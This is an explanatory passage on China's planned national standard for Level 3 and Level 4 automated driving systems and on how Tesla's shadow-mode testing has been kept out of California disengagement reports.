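China was preparing a mandatory national standard in addition to the global regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the standard would contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems (a Level 4 system doesn't rely on a person to take over). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), on China.org.cn's German-language site, added that drafting was complete and that the standard was going through approval in June. The standard introduces standardised test scenarios, which a manufacturer can't pass with shadow-mode logs alone because the system has to respond during the test.

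In a letter to California, Tesla wrote that customers' cars running features in shadow mode "are not autonomous vehicles" and had not driven in autonomous mode as state law defines it, Automotive Testing Technology International reported in 2018. On that reading, a company can run software in shadow mode for billions of miles without having to include the results in its annual disengagement report. Musk had suggested in 2016 that shadow-mode data would persuade regulators, but this reading lets a company choose which results they see.
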